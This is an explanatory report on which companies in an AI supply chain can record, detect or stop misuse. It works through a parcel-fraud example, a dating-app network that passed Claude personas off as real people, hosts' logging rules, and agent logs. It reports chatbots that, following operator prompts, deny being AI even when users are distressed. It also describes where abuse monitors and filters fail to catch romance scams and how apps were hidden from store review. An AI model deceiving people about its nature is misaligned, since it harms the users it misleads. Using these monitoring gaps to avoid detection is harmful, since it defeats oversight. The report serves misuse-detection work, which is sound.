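# Which Layer of the AI Stack Can Observe a Given Harm

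## The layers of the AI stack and what it means to observe a harm

The AI stack is the chain of organisations and computer systems between a trained AI model and the people its output reaches. When someone uses a model to write a fraudulent message or break into a network, several companies are usually involved. One firm trained the model, another may run it, a third may have built the app around it, a fourth delivers the result, and a fifth is the recipient's bank. Each keeps some data about what passes through its own systems and little about the rest. A law or company policy can require any of them to look for fraud, but a firm cannot find it if its data look the same for fraud and for ordinary business.

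Researchers divide the stack in several ways. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes infrastructure companies, data suppliers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies, and users. For tracing a harm, it helps to leave out chip makers and data suppliers, which handle no requests, and to add the services and banks at the far end, giving five layers.

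| Layer | Who occupies it | In the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that trained the model | Anthropic |
| Host | Whoever runs the model on servers and answers requests | Amazon Web Services |
| App builder | The company or person who builds a product on a model reached through a host | An online shop |
| Distribution platform | A service that carries the output to people, such as a social network, messaging service, email provider, phone carrier, app store or ad network | A messaging service |
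| Receiving side | The systems of the person or organisation harmed, and of its bank or security provider | The customer's phone and bank |

### From a customer's message to the reply

Suppose an online shop answers customers through a messaging service, using a support chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude model. The shop accesses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models from many developers.

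A customer types "Where is my parcel?" and the messaging service delivers the question to the shop's account. The shop's software looks up the order and assembles a prompt, which is the text a model receives as input. The prompt includes the customer's question and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the app builder writes and the software attaches to each conversation. The system prompt might give the shop's name, its returns policy and the subjects to avoid. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids talk of the weather, presumably so that nobody takes the answer for a forecast of delays. The customer may be unable to see such instructions, and the app builder often does not watch the conversations as they happen.

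The software sends the prompt to the host through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. Each request includes an API key, a secret string of characters that the host issued to the shop and uses to recognise and bill its account. The key doesn't identify individual customers, so ten thousand customers' questions can arrive at AWS under one account.

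AWS's servers then run the model and return a reply without Anthropic's involvement. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that model developers cannot access the accounts in which AWS runs their models, and AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS does not currently pass prompts or outputs on to them. The shop's software receives the reply, may filter it, and sends it to the messaging service, which delivers it. If the conversation ends in a refund, the customer's bank has a record of a payment from a shop but not of what led to it.

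Here the same person asks the question and gets the answer. In a fraud, the person who prompts the model and the person who receives its output are usually different, and the second may never have used a model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this second person the recipient, someone who experiences the AI's action without any part in producing it. The recipient can often describe the harm best but knows the least about where it came from.

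### One company, several layers

One company can occupy several of the five layers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted the business relationships of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and note that organisations frequently hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for instance, does research, provides models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, host and app builder, whereas the shop's customer had three companies behind the reply. Google is a distribution platform as well, because it runs an email service.

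A company that operates in several layers could compare data that separate companies would never see side by side, but only if it kept the data and its contracts and privacy rules let it combine them. Investigating a given harm therefore requires finding out which layers a company occupied in that case, which can be hard to do from outside. Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers, and their coverage is densest around those. Public documents also leave out private deals, so a victim who knows an app's name often cannot look up whose model it used.

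Layers can also merge at the other end of the chain. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. If the shop ran such an open-weight model on its own machines (self-hosting), it would be both host and app builder, and no outside host would hold the prompts or be able to cut the shop off. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that openness helps visibility less than it seems to, because an inspector can study the weights and still know nothing about the filters, databases and instructions added around them.

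### Record, observation, detection, control

People often say that a company "can see" some misuse of its service. The phrase covers four different things.

- A layer has a record of an event if it holds data about it, whether or not anyone has looked at them.
- It can observe the harm if its record differs enough between harmful and ordinary use for someone to tell the two apart.
- It has detected the harm if it has in fact noticed it in the record.
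- It has control if it can stop or limit the event, for example by refusing a request, blocking a message, banning an account or delaying a payment.

An invented case helps distinguish the layers. A fraudster copies a courier's genuine notice that a parcel is waiting and a small fee is due. He uses a translation app built on a hosted model to translate the notice into Polish. He then replaces the payment link with his own and sends the text to 4,000 strangers over a messaging service.

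The host has a record of the translation request but cannot observe the harm, because the real courier might have made the same request. The messaging service can observe the fraud, since its logs show a two-day-old account sending one link to 4,000 people it had never written to before, which ordinary customers do not do. But nobody has checked the logs that day, so the service does not detect it. The courier detects the fraud when puzzled customers call its office and a clerk works out within the hour what is going on, but it can neither close the sender's account nor recall the money. The victim's bank has control because it could hold the payment, but it cannot observe the fraud, since all it sees is a small sum going to a new payee, like thousands of others that morning.

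No one was careless here, except perhaps the messaging service. A rule requiring the host to try harder would achieve nothing, but the same rule for the messaging service might stop the fraud before most of the 4,000 recipients read the message.

Recording, detection and control are also separate in real arrangements. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic for two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days, with an exception for some approved customers. Automated checks run over the stored text, and AWS staff may read what the checks flag, but both can detect a harm only to the extent that it is observable in the text. AWS can ask the account holder for an explanation and suspend access if the answer is missing or unsatisfactory. Because the account holder is the shop, suspension cuts off the whole chatbot, whereas the shop can block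 the one customer who abuses it.

Whether AWS stores a copy of a message also depends on which model the shop chooses. With Claude Opus 4.8, an older model on the same service, AWS keeps no prompts or outputs, whatever the customer's settings.

Neumann and Singh write that an actor can generally see and control only the components it manages. This is a sound rule of thumb about access, and it explains why seeing and blocking so often seem like the same ability. The parcel fraud shows the rule's limit, because the host managed the server that did the translation, had the full text, and could have refused the job, but had no grounds for refusing.

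### The accountability horizon

A company with poor records of its own might be able to use its neighbours' records, if it knew who those neighbours were. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An actor generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and may know whom those parties deal with, but past that second step it may not know who is involved or where the data go. Even within the horizon its information is incomplete. A host, for example, can know that a customer exists without knowing what the customer's product is for.

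With five layers, the developer and the victim must each see two steps along the chain for both to know who the app builder is. If each sees only one step, the developer knows the host and the victim knows the messaging service, but neither knows who built the app. In a fraud, the app builder may be the fraudster. An extra intermediary in the chain has much the same effect as seeing one step less.

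The chain also changes from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video service that calls a separate face-recognition company only when a face appears in the picture, so the list of participants may be complete only after the event. They suggest that providers could learn more about their customers through "know your customer" checks, like those a bank runs on new clients, and technical monitoring for misuse, but only one or two steps along the chain. They think that tracking data as it passes between companies, or legal rules requiring information about who works with whom, could reveal more distant connections.

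The same thing happens on a smaller scale with system prompts. If a software firm sells the shop a ready-made chatbot and each adds its own instructions, each organisation can see only the part it wrote, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out. An investigator who gets the instructions from the shop may therefore see only part of what the model received.

Cobbe and colleagues' argument is conceptual, but some evidence has since come from local government purchasing in the United States. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that public agencies put to companies selling them AI systems. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine on the sellers' side and ten in public agencies. Sellers who had built on another company's model often could not answer questions about its training data or internals. The researchers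 call this an "inability—not unwillingness" to disclose.

Sellers were also unwilling to disclose some information. They told the interviewers that they kept their methods off the form because competitors might obtain the form through public-records requests. Their claims that they could not answer therefore deserve some suspicion, but are believable for training data, because the developers upstream had not given them that information. A duty to disclose can overcome reluctance, but it cannot produce data that a company never received. The study covers paperwork at the time of purchase and looks mostly upstream, from app builder to developer. It does not measure how far a host can see downstream towards a victim. AWS's rules are more direct evidence of how little a developer may see of live use, since they prevent the developer from seeing any of the text of requests.

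Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the information does not simply travel along the chain. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' systems work together, in which case no single company had it to report.

The last of these is the hardest to picture, but Neumann and Singh give a good example. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a mental-health crisis, and a model writes a reply to match. The employer ends up with a formal report on him, though he was only having a bad afternoon. Each system's log shows a normal input and a plausible output. Someone would have to compare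 the logs to see the mistake, and they belong to different companies.

### The procedure

These distinctions suggest an order of steps for analyzing any particular harm. A layer ruled out at an early step stays ruled out, however much power it has to block.

1. Break the harm into events. In the parcel fraud these include the translation, the opening of the messaging account, the sending and the payment.
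2. Check the records. For each event, write down which layers hold data about it and what the data contain.
3. Check what appears only over time. A single parcel message looks ordinary and 4,000 from a new account do not, so find out who could count them and whether the data last long enough.
4. Test the signal. Ask how often the same pattern occurs in ordinary use, and how many innocent people a rule based on it would catch for each fraudster.
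5. Check whose record it is. The name on an account may not be that of the person using it, and some trails end at a machine that no outside company runs.
6. Choose who acts. Compare the layers that can detect the harm with those that can stop it. Where they are different companies, work out what the first would have to tell the second, and how soon.

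## Breaking a harm into events and listing who records each

The procedure begins with a table that has one row for each event in the harm and one column for each layer. The rows usually come from five stages. In the parcel fraud, these were preparation (opening the messaging account), production (the translation), delivery (the sending), contact (the tap on the link) and loss (the payment). A stage can include several events, and the stages overlap in a conversation that lasts for weeks.

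Each cell gets one of three marks. A layer "sees it" if its record covers the whole event as the row describes it, "sees part" if it holds some of the data, and "sees nothing" if it holds none. The marks describe only what each layer records, because a later step tests whether a record reveals the harm.

Each mark also needs a note of where it came from. Companies rarely publish their logs, so an outsider has to fill many cells by inferring what data a service must have had. This inference is safest when the company could not have done its job without the data. A payment company cannot take a payment without an amount and a payee, and a model cannot answer a message it never received. "Sees nothing" is harder to infer, because a company may hold data that outsiders don't know about.

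### The dating-app network

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. One case concerns a studio in China that ran a network of dating apps. Anthropic calls the studio GTG-15001. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has found abusing AI.

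The studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The apps targeted users in the United States. Users swiped through a feed with roughly three AI personas for each real person. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins in the app.

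The real people were gig workers. The studio recruited them by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. They reassured doubtful users by doing what Claude could not, such as appearing live on camera. For each message, a smaller model from another developer offered the worker three replies to choose from. When no worker was available, the studio's own software supplied fake likes, fake visitors and pre-recorded video. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

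In the table, D marks a cell that Anthropic's report documents and I marks an inference. The table omits the studio, which was the app builder, because it could see almost every event. Anthropic banned the accounts itself, so it was probably the host as well as the developer. The payment companies worked for the studio, but the table lists them on the receiving side because they have records of the same purchases as the user's bank.

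| Event | Anthropic (developer, host) | Other AI providers (developers, perhaps hosts) | App stores (distribution platforms) | Payment companies (receiving side) | Users (receiving side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation: the studio builds the apps with Claude | Sees part (D) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) |
| Production: an image model makes the personas' pictures | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) |
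| Delivery: the stores review the apps | Sees part (D) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (D) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) |
| Delivery: an app presents a persona as a real person | Sees nothing (D) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (D) |
| Contact: Claude, as the persona, chats with the user | Sees it (D) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (D) |
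| Contact: a gig worker sends a suggested reply | Sees part (I) | Sees part (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (D) |
| Contact: a gig worker makes a video call | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (D) |
| Loss: the user buys coins | Sees nothing (D) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (I) | Sees it (I) | Sees it (D) |
| Loss: the user ends up worse off | Sees nothing (I) | Sees nothing (I) | Sees part (I) | Sees part (I) | Sees part (I) |

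Only 11 of the 45 marks are documented. Five are in Anthropic's column, five in the users' and one in the app stores'. The marks for the other AI providers and the payment companies are all inferred, as one would expect when a single company in the chain wrote the account.

### What Anthropic had

Anthropic had the text of the chats. The studio's system prompt told Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Anthropic says the prompt read like an ordinary role-play or companion product. Customers of such a product know that the character is artificial and may well want it to stay in character. This was a fraud because users were promised real people and sold coins on that basis, but neither the promise nor the sales were visible in any exchange. The volume per person was also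 unremarkable, at no more than about 94 messages per user over the two weeks, or roughly seven a day.

Some outside evidence suggests that such chats look harmless. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested three moderation filters that AI companies offer to app builders. They generated 250 week-long dialogues covering the friendly part of a romance scam, before anyone asks for money, and 250 dialogues for each of two blunter kinds of scam. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of the tax scam dialogues but only 2% of the romance dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance dialogues. All three filters' romance flags were mistakes, including one where OpenAI's filter classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

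The test is limited because a language model wrote the dialogues, the filters judged one message at a time, and two of the three check for abusive language, not fraud. An investigator who could see the whole account might do better. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's description of chats with nothing obviously wrong in them.

However, in a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the harm came up in Claude's reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude stayed in persona anyway. The record therefore gave a safeguard against emotional harm signs that a vulnerable person might be getting hurt, but it gave a safeguard against fraud no evidence that anyone was charging that person under false pretences.

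Building the apps left a more revealing record. According to Anthropic, developer documentation showed a controller for the app's screens that was active only during store review. The studio had also varied the names of internal components across the apps to evade stores' checks for near-copies. Anthropic does not explain how it obtained the documentation, but the most likely source is the studio's coding work with Claude.

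An honest dating app has little reason to behave differently for reviewers, so this looks like much better evidence than anything in the chats. But it's unclear whether anyone at Anthropic read the documentation before they suspected the studio, so the case doesn't show whether the documentation could have started the investigation.

### What everyone else had

The other AI providers had partial records at most. One model suggested the gig workers' replies, scored faces for attractiveness and checked photos and voices. Another made the profile pictures. Requests for short replies and edited portraits are very ordinary. Anthropic documents what these models did, but not who ran them. If the studio had downloaded the smaller model and run it on its own machines, that model's developer would have had no record of its use.

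Even Anthropic's record of the messages may not match what users received. When a gig worker chose a suggested reply, it replaced any reply Claude was producing at the same moment. Some of the text in Anthropic's logs may therefore never have reached anyone, and some of what users read came from a worker and a different company's model.

The app stores had the version of each app that the studio wanted reviewers to see. The real apps could open a browser window that sent buyers to outside payment companies. The studio controlled this feature from its own server and could hide it during review. The stores may have handled some coin sales through their own payment systems, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The stores would have held each app's public description, but it is unknown whether the promise of real people appeared there.

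The payment companies had a record of each purchase, presumably with the amount, time, payee and card. Those records would not show who was answering the buyer's messages, and small repeated payments for in-app coins are normal for games and honest dating services.

Users had a profile, a conversation and sometimes a live face on a video call. Asking outright whether they were talking to an AI would probably not have helped. Gressel and colleagues told three leading models of 2025 to play a human character, then asked each one five direct questions, 20 times over. None of the models admitted to being an AI. The studio's personas also stayed in character in nearly all the conversations that Anthropic sampled.

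Unlike any company in the table, users had the advertised promise, the chat and the bill together. The only thing they didn't know was that Claude was writing the replies. Anthropic knew that, but it could learn almost nothing about the promise or the bill from the chats.

### How the table goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to make the events too broad. Suppose an analyst had written a single row, "the studio deceives users with chatbots". Nearly every company held some data about that, so nearly every cell would read "sees part", which would be accurate but useless. The row would also combine Anthropic's records of the chats and of the building work in one cell, hiding the difference between them. An analyst who knew only about the chats would then conclude that Anthropic had no useful evidence.

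If every mark in a row is partial, the row probably needs splitting. Splitting can stop when another split would only produce rows with the same marks. The 2.36 million messages can share a row because the same companies recorded nearly all of them in the same way, but the gig workers' replies need their own row because another company's model is involved.

The columns can also be too coarse. In this case, a single column for "the AI company", covering everything that any model did, would show one observer with the chats, the suggested replies and the pictures. No such observer existed until Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers. Neumann and Singh's rule that an actor generally sees only what it manages applies between AI companies as well as between an AI company and a bank.

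The studio is not the only operation to divide its work this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which covers more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024, lists the use of several models as a growing trend among the people it banned. An analyst who finds one model in a case should therefore ask what else the offender needed, such as a voice, a face or a translation, and whether that model could have supplied it. Claude, for instance, could not take part in a live video call, so the gig workers did.

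A company can also belong in more than one place. Google ran one of the app stores, and its cloud business supplied the servers for the studio's backend, the software behind the apps. Those servers may have held the fullest record of the fraud, including the list of suspicious users. As far as Anthropic's account shows, Google ran no model for the studio there, so it was not a host in the sense used for the five layers, and a table built strictly from those layers would omit the servers. The social networks where gig workers followed users back are also distribution platforms, but an analyst who thinks only of app stores will miss them.

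Leaving out the app builder was safe here only because the studio was both the builder and the fraudster. Anthropic compares the case with one from 2025, in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. That bot's builder needs its own column because it could have held the requested messages without knowing who received them or what the recipients paid.

The last mistake is to leave out the loss, which is easy to do when the table starts from an AI company's report. The report describes what passed through the company's systems, and the money did not. Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case from 凤凰网科技, points out that Anthropic also does not give the users' ages or sex, name the studio or say whether any victim had gone to the police. In romance scams run from scam centres, the model's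 vendor also "may not see any red flags at all", according to Gressel and colleagues, because a person is likely to handle the request for money.

Losses at the other end of the chain are recorded, but not reliably. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a Utah broadcaster's story about the studio, cites FBI data on romance scams alongside the case. Reported losses rose 38% in 2025 to nearly $1 billion, and Americans over 60 lost more than half of that. Nothing links any of this money to the studio's apps. Someone who bought coins at the listed price and never learned who was replying would have had no reason to contact the FBI, so the national figure may miss this kind of loss as well.

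It is therefore better to fill in the loss rows first and work backwards. An investigator who starts from a card payment for coins can ask which company took the payment, which app sent the buyer there and who was answering the buyer's messages. If they start from the chats instead, they find a role-play and may well not investigate further.

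## What each layer's records contain

In the dating-app case, an outsider had to infer most of what each company held. Some of that guesswork is unnecessary because the large hosts publish their rules for what they record by default, and an investigator can read these before asking a company for anything.

The table shows which of five facts each company has when the customer has negotiated no exceptions: the content of the exchange, who pays for the account, who typed the prompt, who received the output, and the outcome, such as a payment. Providers rarely date their rules, so the last column gives the month in which the rule on content was as described. The entries on recipients and outcomes are all inferred from what a service needs in order to operate.

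| Whose record | Content | Paying customer | Person typing | Recipient | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for its own Claude chat app | Yes, until the user deletes it | Yes | Yes, through the account | Only if the text names them | No | December 2026 |
| OpenAI, for its API | Yes, for most functions | App builder's account | A code, if the app builder sends one | Only if the text names them | No | December 2026 |
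| Anthropic, for its API | Yes for Fable and Mythos models, unclear for others | App builder's account | A profile, if the app builder registers one | Only if the text names them | No | December 2026 |
| Google, for its Gemini API | Yes | App builder's account | Not normally | Only if the text names them | No | December 2026 |
| AWS, for Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for most models, flagged or all text for some | App builder's account | Not normally | Only if the text names them | No | December 2026 |
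| Google, for its own models on Google Cloud | Prompts, after a flag | App builder's account | Not normally | Only if the text names them | No | 2025 and December 2026 |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI's models on its cloud | A sample, after signs of abuse | App builder's account | Not normally | Only if the text names them | No | October 2025 |
| Anthropic, for Claude on Microsoft's cloud | Flagged text, and all text for Fable and Mythos models | Identifiers and usage, while Microsoft sends the bill | Not normally | Only if the text names them | No | December 2026 |
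| Independent host of an open-weight model | Depends on the host | App builder's account | Not normally | Only if the text names them | No | Inferred |
| Owner of a self-hosted model | Whatever the owner logs | No account exists | Whatever the owner logs | Whatever the owner logs | Whatever the owner logs | Inferred |
| App builder | Yes, if it keeps logs | Its own subscribers | Yes, if it requires a login | Yes, if the app sends the output | Sometimes | Inferred |
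| Distribution platform | Yes, unless encryption hides it | Sender's or advertiser's account | Only if the sender also wrote the prompt | Yes | Replies, clicks and complaints | Inferred |
| Victim's bank | Payment details only | The victim | No | The victim, if they paid | The payment | Inferred |

The hosts know what the model wrote but very little about what happened next. The platform and the bank know the recipient or the loss but usually not that a model was involved. A bank record contains nothing that corresponds to an API key, so even if these companies pooled their records, they could match a bank's record to a host's only through a detail that happened to appear in both, such as a name, a web link or an account number.

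### What the hosts keep

Among the AI companies, a developer with its own chat app has the fullest record of the person typing. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Claude conversations stay in a user's history until the user deletes them, and Anthropic removes them from its storage within 30 days after that. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company has begun asking some users to prove who they are, for example before they use certain capabilities. An outside firm, Persona, does the checks. For other users, Anthropic presumably has an email address and perhaps a payment card.

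Developers usually keep the text that app builders send through their APIs in an abuse-monitoring log. OpenAI logs prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers, which automatically sort text by risk. It logs requests to generate speech, such as a fraudster's fake voice message, but not the recordings that customers send for transcription or translation, such as a fraudster's calls with his victims. Google also keeps the prompts, added context and outputs that pass through its Gemini API, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

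Anthropic's rules for its API are harder to interpret. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, which suggests that it normally stores them for a while. But *API and data retention* says the company does not retain conversations by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models. Both could be true if Anthropic deletes most text almost at once. An investigator would have to ask whether any text exists for models other than Fable and Mythos.

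A model's developer can influence which records a cloud host keeps without seeing them. AWS says that some developers make human review a condition of access to their models, so Bedrock rejects requests to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 until the customer agrees to that review. For OpenAI's models, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and it exempts four open-weight models altogether. AWS gives no reason for the exemption, but a customer who disliked the monitoring could run those weights elsewhere.

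Google Cloud and Microsoft also start recording after a flag. Under the 2025 version of its cloud rules, also called *Abuse monitoring*, Google logs prompts once its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. Google applies this logging only to some customers, and its staff may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and doesn't pass prompts to OpenAI. Its algorithms look for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse, then select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies. AI models review the sample first without storing the text, and Microsoft stores text only for human reviewers.

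Recording only after a flag is cheaper and more private, but it leaves nothing to examine if the classifier missed the harm. The classifier would probably not have flagged the translated parcel notice, so if the translation app had used one of these services, the text would have been gone by the time the courier's clerk worked out what was happening.

The cloud's name does not always identify the host either. When an app builder buys Claude through Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's servers or its own, and Microsoft also describes Anthropic as the operator. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic keeps flagged content along with classifier scores, identifiers and usage data, while customers pay through their Microsoft account. Microsoft may therefore have the best evidence of who the customer is, while Anthropic may have the best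 evidence of what the customer asked for. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, one run by Google and one by Anthropic, so an investigator needs to know which version an app used before asking either company for records.

The entries for organizations other than the large hosts rely more on inference. An independent host of an open-weight model needs customer accounts for billing, but it can choose whether to keep any text. A messaging service must know where to deliver a message, even when end-to-end encryption stops it from reading the text. A bank learns about the message behind a payment only if the customer mentions it.

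### The account and the person typing

The labels in a host's records, like the shop's API key, usually identify the app builder rather than the person typing. For example, Microsoft separates the prompts it stores for human reviewers by the customer's resource ID, which identifies the part of the cloud account that sent the request.

Suppose one user of the translation app asks for 30 fraudulent notices in a week, among 200,000 requests from honest people. The host sees all of these requests under the app's single account, so it cannot tell whether one person asked for all 30 notices or 30 people asked for one each. It may be able to follow a single conversation, because apps often resend earlier messages with each new message, but it cannot tell which conversations come from the same user.

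The app builder can make that connection if it requires a login and keeps logs. Some hosts encourage logging. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs of Gemini requests and replies that belong to the app builder and are separate from Google's own abuse monitoring. Google turns these logs on by default for one type of request, and for a second type in projects created since 26 October 2026, but the owner can switch them off. Anthropic advises customers who use Claude through Microsoft to log their own activity for at least 30 days. Neither arrangement guarantees that a small app builder will have useful records for an investigator.

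OpenAI offers a partial remedy called a safety identifier, a string of characters that the app builder attaches to a request to represent one user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises creating it by hashing the person's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string, but reversing it is impractical. For visitors who have not logged in, the app builder can send a session ID, which may change with every visit. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them.

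With an identifier, OpenAI could tell that all 30 notices came from one user, but it still would not learn the user's name, location or victims. It also could not reliably follow the same person to another app, because that app might hash an internal account number and produce a different string. Even within one app, the identifier does not carry over between OpenAI's APIs unless the app builder sends it again.

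A hashed identifier can still reveal who a user is. Anyone who has a suspect's email address and knows how the app creates its identifiers can hash the address and search for a match. The identifier is therefore more useful to an investigator who starts with a suspect than to one who starts with a suspicious request.

The identifier also lets the host act against one user without suspending the whole app. OpenAI can delay that user's replies while it runs extra checks, or block the identifier from its models. The app builder then has to stop the blocked person from opening another account. OpenAI describes this kind of blocking for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and its *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar arrangement for hacking, but neither policy mentions fraud. Under the hacking policy, an app builder that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose access for all its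 users.

The host can still receive the identifier when requests from the app go through another company. Vercel, for example, runs a gateway that connects apps to models from several companies, and it lets app builders pass the identifier on.

Anthropic is testing a more detailed record. Under Anthropic's *User Profiles*, an app builder can register each end customer and attach the profile's ID to every request made for that customer. The fields in Anthropic's *List User Profiles* include country, hashed name and email address, account status and the date the customer joined. A profile also shows whether the customer is an end user or a company to which the app builder resells Claude. The joining date could help with the parcel notice, because it distinguishes a courier that has used the translation app for three years from an account opened yesterday. Anthropic does not verify these details,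 and the app builder can leave them blank.

Identifiers of this kind are designed for cases where the app builder is honest and the user is not. In the dating apps, the studio was dishonest and the people typing to Claude were its victims, so accurate identifiers would have led to the victims rather than the studio.

### Who knows the instructions

To judge a request, a company also needs to know what the app is for. A user might type, "Tell her I've lost my passport and need money to get home." In an app for writing novels this is dialogue, but in one that drafts private messages it may be the start of a fraud. The system prompt is often the host's only evidence of what the app is for.

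When several firms add instructions, each may know only its own. The host receives the combined text but may not be able to tell who wrote which part, or whether the description of the product is true, as with the dating studio's prompt. A shop that bought a ready-made chatbot can see a customer's complaint and the reply that caused it, but not the vendor's instruction behind the reply.

Asking the model for its system prompt is not a reliable way to recover it. *Position is Power* cites a system prompt suggested by Microsoft's OpenAI service that tells the model to refuse such requests because its rules are confidential. The system prompt can also affect the reply. The paper compared six commercial models and found that they described demographic groups with more bias when the same demographic details were in the system prompt instead of the user's message. An investigator who re-enters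 a customer's message without the system prompt may therefore get a different answer from the one that caused the harm.

A provider can identify some harmful content without knowing who sent it or what the app is for. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention. Such images are illegal in any context, whereas the legality of most text used in fraud depends on the sender and the app.

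### What agent logs add

An agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run commands, open web pages or send email as well as write text. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and the details of the action. A program carries out the action and sends the result back to the model. A tool-call log records these steps, usually with their times.

A log of an agent's tool calls can fill some of the empty cells in the table. If a chatbot drafts a fraudulent email, the host has the text but may not have the recipient's address. If an agent sends the email, the tool call has to include the address, and the result may show that the mail server accepted the message. The log won't show whether the recipient believed the message or lost money.

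Who holds a tool's log depends largely on where the tool runs. With Anthropic's API, the customer's machines run the tools that execute commands, edit files and control a browser or screen, and the screenshots and files stay on those machines. Anthropic runs a separate code execution tool on its own servers and may keep that tool's data for up to 30 days. If the model fetches a web page, the site's publisher may have a record of the visit. Agents can also connect to outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking models to tools. OpenAI warns that those services keep data under their own rules.

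Both developers also offer agents that they manage themselves, and they store the session data until the customer deletes it, although Anthropic lets some customers host their own agents and keep the transcripts. Cloud providers add audit logs, which record "who did what, where, and when," according to Google's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. These logs are stored in the customer's project, so the customer may have the best account of what an agent did even when a large company runs the model.

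The customer has the best log, which is useful when the customer is an honest business whose agent has gone wrong. But a customer who is the offender has good reason to delete it. The host may still have the tool calls and their results, but it cannot verify the results if the tool ran on the offender's machine. A log from the receiving side, such as the mail server's, would be better evidence.

App builders probably vary a great deal in what they record. OpenAI advises builders whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call and keep audit logs. *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide from the research organisation RAND, recommends similar records, but it mostly points readers to commercial monitoring products and doesn't specify what a log should contain.

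### The 2020 proposal to look for misuse

The idea that AI companies should search their customers' usage for signs of misuse predates ChatGPT. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2020) proposed it for companies that sold ready-made models for tasks such as face recognition and translation. These companies mostly left customers alone, apart from a few simple limits, such as Amazon's maximum of 100 detected faces per image.

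The researchers started from data the companies already had. Customers paid by the request, so each company was already counting requests for billing. It could also record the inputs and outputs, build a profile of each customer's normal use, and look for what the researchers called misuse indicators. A customer that analysed large numbers of different faces might be watching a whole population, while one that kept searching for the same face in pictures from many places might be tracking someone. A customer that looked for both faces and protest placards in the same images might be screening a demonstration, but the company would notice only if it compared the customer's use of two services.

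For unforeseen risks, Javadi and colleagues suggested comparing customers with their own past behaviour and with one another. They said an unusual pattern would justify a closer look but would not prove misuse. They did not test any of the indicators, and their examples are easier to detect than most fraud. The purpose of a request to recognise faces in a crowd is partly clear from the request itself, which is much less true of a request to translate a parcel notice.

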